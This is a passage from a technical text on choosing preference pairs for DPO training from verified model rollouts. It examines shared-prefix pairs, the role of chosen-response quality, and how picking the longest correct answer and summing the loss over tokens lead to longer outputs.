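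A second score makes prompts usable even when every rollout passes. For the phone-operating agent described earlier, Liu and colleagues sorted prompts into three cases. If some rollouts were correct, they paired the best-reasoned correct one with the incorrect one whose reasoning helped least. If all were correct, they rejected one that reached the right command through an unhelpful stage. If none were correct, they used the reference reasoning as the chosen response.

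### Pairs that branch from a shared prefix

A correct rollout and an independent incorrect one differ in many ways that didn't affect the outcome. In a long task, a single decision may determine which one succeeds, but DPO applies the preference label to each whole response. One remedy is to have the two responses share an opening, called a prefix, and diverge at a chosen point. The shared tokens then contribute equally to both implicit rewards and cancel out of the margin between them.

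In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for an agent that uses software tools to complete tasks, such as finding a note and updating a reminder. The agent worked in simulated environments whose state a program could save and restore. It first ran through a task, always taking its most probable action, while the program saved the state before each decision. The program kept up to ten of these saved states, restored each one, and had the agent sample two alternative decisions from it. The agent then continued from each alternative to the end of the task, again always taking its most probable action. This required at most 21 complete runs per task, one for the original and two for each saved state.

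An automatic check of the final state marked each run as a success or a failure. Where decisions from the same point led to different outcomes, the one that led to success became the chosen response and the other the rejected one. The loss covered only these two decisions. The context before them averaged 3,340 tokens, and the rest of each run served only to determine the label. The chosen decisions averaged 68.4 tokens and the rejected ones 69.9, so there was almost no length gap, although no rule required this. (Pairs made by editing a single trajectory can hold length fixed by design.)

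DPO on 1,150 of these pairs added between 2.2 and 3.4 points on three tool-use benchmarks. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, supervised fine-tuning on 30,395 successful runs had already raised the score from 52.4 to 85.1, and DPO raised it to 88.2. The gain is impressive for so few pairs, but Yuan and colleagues did not compare them with the same number of pairs from independent runs. The labels also depend on what the agent did after each decision, so a good decision followed by a mistake could end up as the rejected response.

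Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, compared pairs of independent responses with pairs that share a prefix. They wrote prompts with several requirements that code can check, such as an exact number of parentheses, and scored each response by how many it met. The shared-prefix pairs came from a tree search, which extends a partial response in several directions. They matched the two training sets in size and in the scores within pairs.

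Shared prefixes helped slightly in most settings, but Kim and colleagues concluded that the benefit is usually too small to justify the search. The benefit was largest when the two responses were close in quality. When chosen responses met all four requirements and rejected ones met three, a shared prefix raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 76.7% to 79.6%. When rejected responses met only one requirement, the score rose from 79.2% to 79.5%. A plausible reason is that a small difference in quality is easily lost among the other differences between two independent texts, and a shared prefix removes many of those.

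### What a model learns from a pair

All these rules assume that the correct response should be the chosen one. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems using a 4-billion-parameter model and built four sets of pairs. One set had correct chosen responses and incorrect rejected ones, as usual, and another reversed the labels. In a third set both responses were correct, and in a fourth both were incorrect. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO.

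All four sets improved the model's mathematics. It scored about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. The usual arrangement did best, and the pairs with two incorrect responses did worst. Even training the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones raised its score. On science and engineering questions, which were not in the training data, the order was slightly different:

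| Chosen response | Rejected response | Score on science and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | 57.26% |
| incorrect | incorrect | 57.09% |
| correct | correct | 56.72% |
| incorrect | correct | 56.63% |

Training on the sets with incorrect rejected responses gives higher scores, which suggests that the model learns more from what to avoid than from what to imitate. But the scores in the table differ by at most about 0.6 points, and run-to-run variation could account for much of that.

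Lee and colleagues infer that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning, not from whether the answer is right. They had a judging model rate solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence (whether each step follows from the last), whether the arithmetic is right and how much of the text is redundant. They then kept the pairs with the largest difference on one quality at a time. Step coherence was the most reliable quality to select by. The best 5,000 pairs worked about as well as the full set of 16,500.

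This supports selecting pairs by reasoning quality, but it doesn't explain why the model trained on reversed labels still improved. Correct solutions presumably tend to be better reasoned than incorrect ones, so that model was mostly learning to prefer worse reasoning. Some of the gain must come from something all four sets share. They used the same problems and the same source of solutions, and either could have mattered.

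Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Their argument begins with the distribution that minimises the DPO loss, on the assumption that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

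Here $\pi_c(y \mid x)$ is how often response $y$ appears as the chosen response to prompt $x$, and $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ is how often it appears as the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its weight multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Real training stops long before this limit, but the formula shows the direction in which training moves the model. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_c$, and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that a model is unlikely to become much better than the chosen responses it learns from.

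In their experiments, a reward model scored responses to general requests, and they built datasets that varied the quality of the chosen responses and the gap in score between chosen and rejected. The table gives the change in accuracy or win rate, in points, from two comparisons of each kind:

| What changed | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, similar gap | +7.1 to +8.7 | +0.7 to +2.8 |
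| Wider gap, roughly similar chosen responses | +3.0 to +4.6 | +0.4 to +2.5 |
| Wider gap, identical chosen responses | +0.8 to +1.4 | −0.3 to −0.1 |

The last row is the cleanest test of the gap. In the middle row, the chosen responses in the wide-gap datasets also had somewhat higher scores, which probably explains most of the improvement. The evidence that chosen quality matters is therefore strong for general requests. The effect on GSM8K is much smaller. In a separate experiment that kept the rejected responses the same and improved the chosen ones in four steps, GSM8K accuracy was 79.3%, 78.6%, 79.5% and 80.4%.

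### Where the findings pull apart

On mathematics, the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because in both the choice of pairs made only a small difference. They disagree more clearly about whether a model can learn from responses worse than its own. Lee and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Nobody checked the answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses made the model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on verified solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. This suggests that the quality of the chosen responses does not limit how much a model can improve.

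Lee and colleagues also found that scores on science and coding improved when a stronger model wrote the chosen responses. They attribute this to the wider gap between the two models. But the 3-billion-parameter model always wrote the rejected responses, so the chosen responses got better as the gap widened. Pan and colleagues' explanation therefore fits the result equally well.

Kim and colleagues separated the two factors on tasks that code can check. These are IFEval scores after training on prompts with four requirements:

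| Requirements met by chosen minus rejected | Chosen met 3 of 4 | Chosen met all 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 77.4% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 74.1% |

Here the gap matters, and the quality of the chosen response hardly does. But these chosen responses differed by only one requirement, while those of Pan and colleagues ranged from poor to the best of several models' attempts. Kim and colleagues limit their claim to chosen responses that are "reasonably correct". Quality may matter a great deal up to some level and not much beyond it.

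The source of the chosen responses probably matters too. Pan and colleagues took theirs from collections written largely by other models, which gave their model something new to imitate. When they sampled rejected responses from the model in training, DPO scored only slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, at 37.6% against 35.8%. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, the chosen responses were mostly solutions the model could already write, yet training it to prefer them over incorrect solutions still gained about eight points over fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone. A model learning from its own rollouts has less to gain by imitation, so more of what it learns comes from the rejected responses. If this is right, a developer who trains on verified rollouts should worry about correct solutions that the verifier has marked as failures before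 worrying about which correct solution to choose.

### The choice among correct rollouts

When several rollouts pass, the basic procedure takes them in the order they came. *Q-Reflector* also takes its rejected responses in that order, without ranking them by difficulty. *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026), which trains a model to turn questions into database queries, draws both responses in a pair at random from 16 rollouts in each of two modes, with and without a chain of thought. HS-STaR and the phone agent choose by score. A developer could just as well choose by length without changing the verifier's marks.

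Accuracy changes so little between these rules that it is a poor guide to which is best, but the rules can still differ in what else they teach. By Pan and colleagues' formula, DPO amplifies any feature more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, whether or not it helps the model reach the right answer. Choosing at random or in order gives the chosen responses the average length of the correct rollouts, which in Natalia's case is 85 tokens, compared with 24 for the incorrect ones. Choosing by score can change the average length of the chosen responses if the scoring model has a length bias.

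## What choosing the longest correct answer does to the data

When several rollouts pass, a developer can choose the one with the most tokens (the longest-correct rule), the one with the fewest (the shortest-correct rule), or one at random (the random-correct rule). In Natalia's case, the longest-correct rule gives C and the shortest-correct rule gives A.

### The case for the longest

Long solutions have some advantages. They leave room for checking, as in rollout B, which subtracts to confirm its sum, while A doesn't. A small model may learn more easily from a solution that shows each step than from one that jumps to the result. And a correct answer that comes after a line or two may be a lucky guess, which is less likely after a long calculation.

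Supervised fine-tuning provides some evidence for this. *Select2Reason* sorted a collection of problems by the length of their reasoning traces, then trained models on the longest, middle or shortest 2%, 5% and 10%. Training on the longest or middle traces improved models more than training on the shortest. The long traces contained more reflection, backtracking and planning.

The argument applies less clearly to preference pairs. In *Marco-o1 v2*, a paper on training small reasoning models, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend the longest correct solutions for supervised fine-tuning but the shortest correct ones for DPO. In their preliminary experiments, length affected the results of DPO but made no such difference to fine-tuning.

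### Nine ways to pair the same eight rollouts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a harder problem than Natalia's. Five are correct, with lengths of 420, 510, 640, 980 and 1,450 tokens. Three are incorrect, with lengths of 700, 1,100 and 1,900. The length gap of a pair is the number of tokens in the chosen response minus the number in the rejected one. For the random choices, the table uses average lengths:

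| Chosen response | Shortest incorrect (700) | Random incorrect (1,233) | Longest incorrect (1,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest correct (1,450) | +750 | +217 | −450 |
| Random correct (800) | +100 | −433 | −1,100 |
| Shortest correct (420) | −280 | −813 | −1,480 |

The choice of which incorrect response to reject affects the length gap (chosen minus rejected) as much as the choice of which correct response to prefer. Preferring the longest correct response instead of the shortest adds 1,030 tokens to the gap, and rejecting the shortest incorrect response instead of the longest adds 1,200. A developer who prefers the longest correct response but also rejects the longest incorrect one gets a negative gap.

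Random choice isn't neutral either. The correct rollout is shorter in 12 of the 15 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect rollout, so pairs drawn at random favour shorter answers. When the failures are long, one could even defend the longest-correct rule as a counterweight. The answer it picks is on average 217 tokens longer than a random failure, half the 433-token gap that random choice gives in the other direction. In Natalia's case, the correct rollouts are already longer than the incorrect ones, and the rule raises the average gap from 61 tokens to 136.

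Pairing the longest correct rollout with the shortest correct one produces a length gap of 1,030 tokens and a label unrelated to correctness. Such pairs are tempting because so many prompts yield no ordinary pair, with one correct answer and one wrong one. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran eight rollouts on each problem in two widely used training sets. The eight answers were all correct or all wrong on 53% of the problems in one set and 73% in the other.

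Mu and colleagues instead used the easy problems to encourage brevity, adding a bonus for shorter correct responses to GRPO training. Average length on four mathematics benchmarks fell by about a quarter, from 6,057 tokens to 4,492, with accuracy close to its original level. With the same cap on response length but no bonus, it fell by only 5.6%. Much of what the model originally wrote was evidently unnecessary, so a rule that prefers the longest correct answer may favor unnecessary text.

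Choosing the longest correct response also selects for whatever habits make responses long. For a fact-checking agent, these might involve how many searches it makes or how it divides up the task. *EAVer* (2026) lists both among the differences between sampled responses.

### More samples, longer extremes

Sampling more correct rollouts tends to make the longest one longer, even when the model hasn't changed. If lengths follow a normal distribution, the longest of 2 averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the longest of 8 about 1.4, and the longest of 32 about 2.1. With a mean of 800 tokens and a standard deviation of 400, the longest of 8 correct rollouts would average about 1,370 tokens and the longest of 32 about 1,630.

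The more correct rollouts a problem has, the further the longest one tends to be above the mean length, and easy problems have the most correct rollouts. If a developer samples 32 rollouts per prompt, the longest correct one averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on a hard problem with 8 correct rollouts, and 2.1 on an easy problem with 31. Choosing the longest therefore selects the most extreme outliers on the problems where extra length is least likely to be useful.

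The length gap grows further if the developer also uses the shortest incorrect answer as the rejected one. If correct and incorrect answers have the same length distribution, again with a standard deviation of 400 tokens, the expected gap is about 820 tokens with four rollouts of each kind and about 1,410 with sixteen of each.

Real lengths have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. *The Virtues of Brevity* (Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared the longest and shortest of five sampled solutions per problem. The most common length was the same in both groups, but the longest solutions had a long right tail. With a tail like this, extra samples raise the maximum more than they would under a normal distribution. For example, if the logarithm of length is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the longest of 8 samples is typically twice the median length, and the longest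 of 32 is 2.8 times the median. The maximum eventually stops growing when it reaches the cap on response length.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 chains of thought per competition mathematics question from each of four models. The longest chain had between 30% and 71% more tokens than a random one, depending on the model. These figures include incorrect chains, so those for correct chains alone would differ somewhat.

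### Compounding over rounds

The longest-correct rule picks the longest correct response the current model writes, with no target length, so if one round of training makes responses longer, the next round chooses from longer responses. Pairs whose chosen response is longer than the rejected one do tend to lengthen a model's output, because the DPO loss sums over tokens.

A rough calculation shows how this could compound over several rounds. Suppose each round moves the model's average length a quarter of the way towards the average length of the chosen responses, and the standard deviation stays at half the model's average. With five correct rollouts per prompt, the longest is typically about 58% above the average, so the average grows by about 14.5% per round, from 800 tokens to about 1,375 after four rounds. If the standard deviation instead stayed at 400 tokens, the average would grow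 by about 116 tokens per round, reaching about 1,264 after four. The quarter is an invented figure, and actual growth would also depend on the rejected responses and the training settings.

The resampling that helped accuracy in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments also lets a length bias build on itself. This can't happen when a developer collects one set of pairs and trains on it once. The cap on rollout length slows the growth. If long rollouts also fail more often, that slows it too, because fewer of them are available to choose.

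### Several attempts at one question

Long answers fail more often. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH from two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. They ranked the answers to each question by length, which kept difficulty constant. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the most accurate length rank was in the shorter half, but the shortest answer was the most accurate in only one. The second-shortest was the most accurate in two and the fourth-shortest in one.

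In every combination, the shortest answer was correct for more than 60% of questions. The longest answer was wrong and the second-longest correct on about 5% of questions for one model and 10% for the other. The limit of about 8,000 tokens probably caused some of these failures, since answers that reach it are long and usually wrong. On MATH, incorrect answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000, which suggests that many incorrect answers reached the limit.

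Hassid and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out chains that didn't finish within about 32,000 tokens, and they used larger models. For each question they took the shortest, a random and the longest of the 20 chains. These are the average accuracies on three mathematics competitions, with 30 questions each:

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super, 49 billion parameters | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
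| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32 billion | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 670 billion | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

With only 90 questions, the shortest chain's smaller leads over a random chain could be noise, but the drop from a random chain to the longest is too large and too regular to be noise. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, the longest chain was between 8 and 13 points less accurate than the shortest.

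The size of the effect depends on the task. Dinardi and colleagues found that the longest of five solutions was 7 to 11 points less accurate than the shortest on competition mathematics, but the gap was less than 3 points on programming problems. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones trained to be concise may behave differently.

A likely reason for the pattern is that a model keeps writing when its solution is going wrong. *Re²* (2026) found that incorrect chains were noticeably longer than correct ones during reinforcement learning, because in many failing attempts the model tried to extend or patch a flawed beginning. Hassid and colleagues counted words that suggest a change of course, such as "wait" and "alternatively". On the mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 95 of these words in correct chains and 352 in incorrect ones.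 Long chains have more words of every kind, but even among chains of similar length, correct ones usually had fewer of these words. The exception was the full DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics.

### Long questions and long answers

Across questions, length mostly reflects difficulty. Hassid and colleagues divided the mathematics questions into thirds by how often each model solved them. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, correct chains averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third and 14,400 on the hardest. Incorrect chains on the easiest third averaged 13,700, so a length typical of an incorrect chain on an easy question can be normal for a correct one on a hard question.

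Su and colleagues saw the same pattern among questions that a model always got right. One of the two models they compared averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both solved every time, and 2,833 on questions that only it solved every time. The longer answers were to harder questions and were no less accurate.

Much of the enthusiasm for long traces comes from comparisons across different questions. The longest traces in a collection belong largely to its harder questions, so when *Select2Reason* trained on them, it was also choosing harder material. The longest-correct rule chooses among rollouts on a single prompt, so it can't shift the data toward harder prompts.

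Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, ran experiments of both kinds, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples each time. To choose questions, they had another model answer each one and kept the questions with the longest responses. When they chose mathematics questions this way, the fine-tuned model scored 66.0% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.6% when they chose questions at random.

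To choose answers, they sampled 16 from DeepSeek-R1 for each question and kept the 8 longest or the 8 shortest. The table gives the average scores in percent:

| Training questions | All benchmarks, longest | All benchmarks, shortest | Same subject, longest | Same subject, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 41.0 | 42.0 | 26.9 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | 40.5 | 41.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 |
| Science | 37.5 | 36.2 | 48.8 | 47.5 |

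Choosing long answers gave slightly worse results overall for code and mathematics and slightly better results for science. On benchmarks in the same subject, long answers scored higher in all three subjects, but only the science lead looks larger than the noise, and only slightly. Choosing questions with long responses raised mathematics scores by more than nine points, while choosing long answers over short ones raised them by 0.2.

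### When both answers have passed

The accuracy figures above describe rollouts before verification. The longest-correct rule chooses only among rollouts that passed, so the higher failure rate of long rollouts doesn't count directly against the one it picks. It would be a strong argument against choosing the longest of all rollouts.

The lower accuracy of long attempts still matters indirectly after verification, because verifiers make mistakes. In the table from Hassid and colleagues, the 49-billion-parameter model's shortest attempts were right 63.4% of the time and its longest 28.9%. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, whatever their length. Among the attempts that pass, about 3% of the shortest and 12% of the longest would be wrong. This difference nearly disappears with exact answer matching, which almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it could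 matter a lot with a weak test suite or a lenient judging model.

The lucky-guess argument for long solutions has a similar weakness. A long solution is less likely to be a blind guess, but nobody has shown that it is less likely to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. An attempt that starts badly and is patched several times has several chances to reach the right number, and it may do so without ever fixing the reasoning.

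Dinardi and colleagues compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, counting expressions of uncertainty per hundred words so that length alone would not raise the count. The longer solution had the higher rate in 58% to 68% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. This suggests that some of the floundering in failed attempts is also present in long successful ones. However, the list of expressions includes "let me check" and "if" along with "maybe" and "not sure", so the count doesn't distinguish aimless doubt from the careful checking that makes long solutions attractive.

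Training results don't settle the matter. Hassid and colleagues sampled ten solutions from QwQ for each of 1,000 problems and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest, the longest or a random solution to each problem. Average accuracy on the three competitions was 57.9% with the shortest solutions, 56.0% with the longest and 56.3% with random ones. They appear to have selected by length alone, so the short set probably contained more correct solutions, which might explain its lead of less than two points.

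Correctness may matter less in fine-tuning than expected. When Guha and colleagues used a small model to remove mathematics answers it classified as wrong, the overall score was 40.0%, compared with 41.6% when they removed answers at random. But the small model may just have been bad at identifying wrong answers.

On the hardest third of the GPQA Diamond questions, correct chains were as long as incorrect ones for one of the four models and slightly longer for the other three, so a developer has no particular reason to distrust a long solution to such a question if it passed. A solution that goes wrong and recovers might even teach a model to recover. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that training on short chains could discourage useful backtracking, though their own results showed no such harm.

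All of these training comparisons used supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected response. In DPO, the same 1,450-token solution could be 750 tokens longer or 450 tokens shorter than the rejected response, depending on which one it is paired with, so training on it could make the model's responses longer or shorter.

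## How DPO turns a length gap into longer answers

DPO can lengthen a model's answers for two reasons. If the chosen responses are mostly longer than the rejected ones, length predicts the label, and the model can learn to write more. The loss also sums a term over every token, so a long response has more influence on training than a short one. This second effect applies to any pair whose responses differ in length, even in a dataset where the chosen response is longer only half the time.

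### A toy model of stopping

A toy model whose only choice is whether to stop after each token can illustrate the effect of the data. It stops with probability $h$ each time, so it writes $1/h$ tokens on average. To write exactly $n$ tokens, it must continue $n-1$ times and then stop, which has probability $(1-h)^{n-1}h$. The reference model works the same way, with a fixed stopping probability $h_0$.

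For a chosen response of $n_c$ tokens and a rejected one of $n_r$, stopping contributes this much to the margin:

$$m_{\text{stop}} = \beta\,(n_c - n_r)\,\log\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}$$

Each response stops exactly once, so the factors for the final stop cancel and only the length gap remains. If the chosen response is longer in every pair, lowering $h$ reduces the loss however low $h$ already is, so this term sets no best length.

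In the example with eight rollouts, pairing the longest correct response with the shortest incorrect one gave a gap of 750 tokens. With that gap, β at 0.1 and a reference model that averages 800 tokens, the toy gives these figures:

| Average length after training | Margin from stopping |
|---|---|
| 800 tokens | 0 |
| 1,600 tokens | 0.047 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.084 |
| no end | 0.094 |

The margin from stopping never exceeds about 0.094, which would lower the loss only from 0.693 to 0.647. In the earlier example with rollouts A and D, the margin reached 0.7. So each pair pushes the model only weakly towards longer answers, but every pair pushes in that direction, while what a model can learn about content varies from problem to problem.

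The toy model can have a best length if the chosen response is shorter in some pairs. Suppose the two responses always differ by 750 tokens. If the chosen response is longer in 51% of pairs, the loss is lowest at an average of about 1,390 tokens. At 52%, the best length is about 5,450 tokens, and above roughly 52.3% there is again no best length. A very slight imbalance toward longer chosen responses could therefore make the model's answers much longer, if training ran for long enough.

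When the chosen responses are always shorter, raising $h$ increases the toy model's margin without limit. *REFA* (2024) describes this case in real models, which learn to end early as a shortcut after training mostly on short examples.

The toy model has the same stopping probability for every prompt and position, whereas a real model almost never ends mid-sentence and usually ends soon after giving its answer. A few positions therefore matter far more than the rest. Suppose the reference model has a 90% chance of ending after "The answer is 72", but the chosen response goes on to check the sum again. Cutting that chance to 50% makes continuing five times as likely and adds 0.1 × log 5, or 0.16, to the chosen response's implicit reward. That is more than the toy model can gain from 750 ordinary tokens. The longest-correct rule probably picks many responses of this kind, because a rollout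 that continues past a likely stopping point tends to be long.

A real model can also write longer answers without any change in its stopping behavior. If it learns to start a second calculation, for example, the answer ends later. The wording of the responses also contributes to the margin, and once the margin is large, the weight σ(−margin) shrinks, so length has less effect on the update.

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about stopping in real models. They trained models for therapy dialogues with autistic children, using chosen responses that averaged 16.3 characters and rejected ones that averaged 12.8. DPO shifted the probability of the token that ends a response, and this shift correlated with very long outputs and repetition. The correlation fits the toy model, but it doesn't show that the length gap caused the shift.

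### The sum over tokens

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.001 and lowers that of every rejected token by the same amount. With β at 0.1, a rejected response of 700 tokens adds 0.07 to the margin. A chosen response of 1,450 tokens adds 0.145, and one of 420 tokens adds 0.042. The margin is therefore 0.215 with the long chosen response and 0.112 with the short one, although the change per token is the same size in both cases.

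Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, say that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when the chosen response is much shorter. They argue that the overestimated pairs contribute more to training, so the model learns to prefer long, plausible responses to short, sound ones. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses this argument to justify averaging over tokens instead of summing.

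At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so a long response has more influence because it has more tokens. A larger margin then reduces a pair's weight, which partly offsets this. In the example, the weight falls to 0.446 for the pair with the long chosen response and 0.472 for the other. The weights differ by about 5%, while the long response has three and a half times as many tokens. Token count therefore matters much more at this stage, though the difference in weights could become as important later.

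DPO's sum over tokens gives a longer response more influence, whether it is chosen or rejected. When the longer response is the rejected one, DPO pushes its probability down. Whether outputs grow should therefore depend on which responses are usually longer, the chosen or the rejected.

To test for length dependence, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of about 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests with AI-scored responses. The chosen response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each. Its average score on five benchmarks was 49.7% before training, 51.0% after training on the subset with longer chosen responses, and 40.6% after training on the subset with shorter ones. On IFEval, the score fell from 37.2% to 6.0% with shorter chosen responses.

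When the researchers changed the loss to use equal numbers of tokens from both responses, training on the pairs with shorter chosen responses gave a score of 49.7%. This is good evidence that the loss caused much of the collapse, even if the two subsets also differed in quality. It is weaker evidence about verbosity, since these are benchmark scores and not output lengths.

Equalising the token count doesn't remove a preference for longer answers from the labels. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained models on MultiPref, a collection of human votes in which the longer answer is sometimes the better one. With the equal-token loss, the models wrote even longer answers than with plain DPO, at both model sizes tested. Something in the pairs other than the number of terms in the sum must have driven the growth.

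### The argument from sequence likelihood

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different argument. They treat the loss as a function of two numbers, the probabilities of the whole chosen response and the whole rejected one, and ask how sensitive it is to each. The ratio of the two sensitivities is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}$$

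Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long responses usually have much lower probabilities. This makes the DPO loss more sensitive to the probability of the longer response in a pair. Liu and colleagues infer that DPO mainly makes the chosen response more likely when it is longer, and mainly suppresses the rejected response when that is longer. Suppressing a long rejected response needn't make the short chosen one more likely. The researchers attribute verbosity to the model learning to write the long chosen responses while neglecting the short ones.

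The algebra is correct, but the inference about training doesn't follow. Training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities of whole responses directly. A small change in a parameter changes a response's probability by that probability times the change in its logarithm. The loss's sensitivity to each probability has that same probability in its denominator, so the two cancel. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) write the gradient in terms of the parameters. The gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities then have coefficients of equal size, β times σ(−margin), and opposite signs.

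If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3, a chosen response of 1,450 tokens and a rejected one of 700 differ by 225 in log-probability, so the ratio in the formula is more than 10⁹⁷. Without the cancellation, updates would be that lopsided, and the rejected response would have no detectable effect on training.

The two arguments agree about pairs with a long chosen response but not about pairs with a long rejected one:

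| Longer response | Prediction from the token sum | Prediction from sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Longer outputs | Longer outputs |
| Rejected | Shorter outputs | Little pull towards the short chosen response |

Liu and colleagues reduced the influence of the extra tokens in long rejected responses, left chosen responses unchanged, and found that average output length on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 393 tokens to 351. Under the token-sum prediction, outputs should have become longer, because the change weakened the push against long responses. Perhaps the smaller margins kept more weight on pairs with short chosen responses, so training raised the probability of those responses further. Whatever the explanation, equal coefficients on the log-probabilities don't guarantee equal effects on length.

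The measured growth in response length also varies more than either argument suggests. In Liu and colleagues' six settings, DPO lengthened responses on AlpacaEval 2 by between 8% and 41%. On another set of questions, one of the same models wrote less after DPO, 321 tokens compared with 359. Lu and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model went from 262 tokens to 372, while Llama3-8B-Instruct barely changed, going from 421 to 422. They credit Meta's extensive earlier training for this. But Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset, and its responses grew from 326 tokens to 393, so the training or sampling settings probably mattered too.

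### A slight lean and a doubled output

In the best-known measurement, Park, Ermon and colleagues (*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets of human votes, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's responses were about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than nearly anything it had trained on.

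On the conversations, responses almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Further training made responses longer but didn't improve the win rate. GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, so even the early gain may partly reflect length.

The toy model gives one reason why such a slight lean could be enough. When margins are small, its loss is lowest where $\log\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}$ is about twice the average length gap, divided by β times the average squared gap. With β at 0.1 and the two lengths in a pair treated as independent, the loss for the conversations is lowest at about 173 tokens, a little over twice the average in the data. The close match is partly luck, because the same calculation for the summaries gives no length that minimizes the loss. But the formula implies that a smaller β produces longer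 responses, which Park and colleagues found across the three values of β they tried.

Their own explanation is that the implicit reward extrapolates badly. For responses in the dataset, it had little or no correlation with length. For new responses from the trained model, which were often far longer, length explained between 30% and 46% of its variance. They compare this to a familiar failure of ordinary reward models, which can score responses inaccurately when those responses are unlike anything in the training data.

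At least part of that correlation has a simpler cause. When a response comes from the trained model, the expected log-ratio at each token is never negative, because the model on average gives its own choices at least as high a log-probability as the reference model does. Longer responses sum more of these terms, so they tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training taught the model nothing about length. The trained model didn't generate the responses in the dataset, so their log-ratios can average to a positive or negative number. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of extrapolation. The doubled output is stronger evidence, although it doesn't identify the mechanism.

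Later work is consistent with both explanations. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that when Park and colleagues penalised length, outputs became shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in 11 of 12 settings. The correlation would persist like this if it came partly from the sum itself. The same paper cites an experiment that searched for a DPO-trained summariser's most probable responses. Response length increased sharply when the search kept more than five candidates at a time. This is harder to attribute to the sum, because each extra token can only lower a response's probability.

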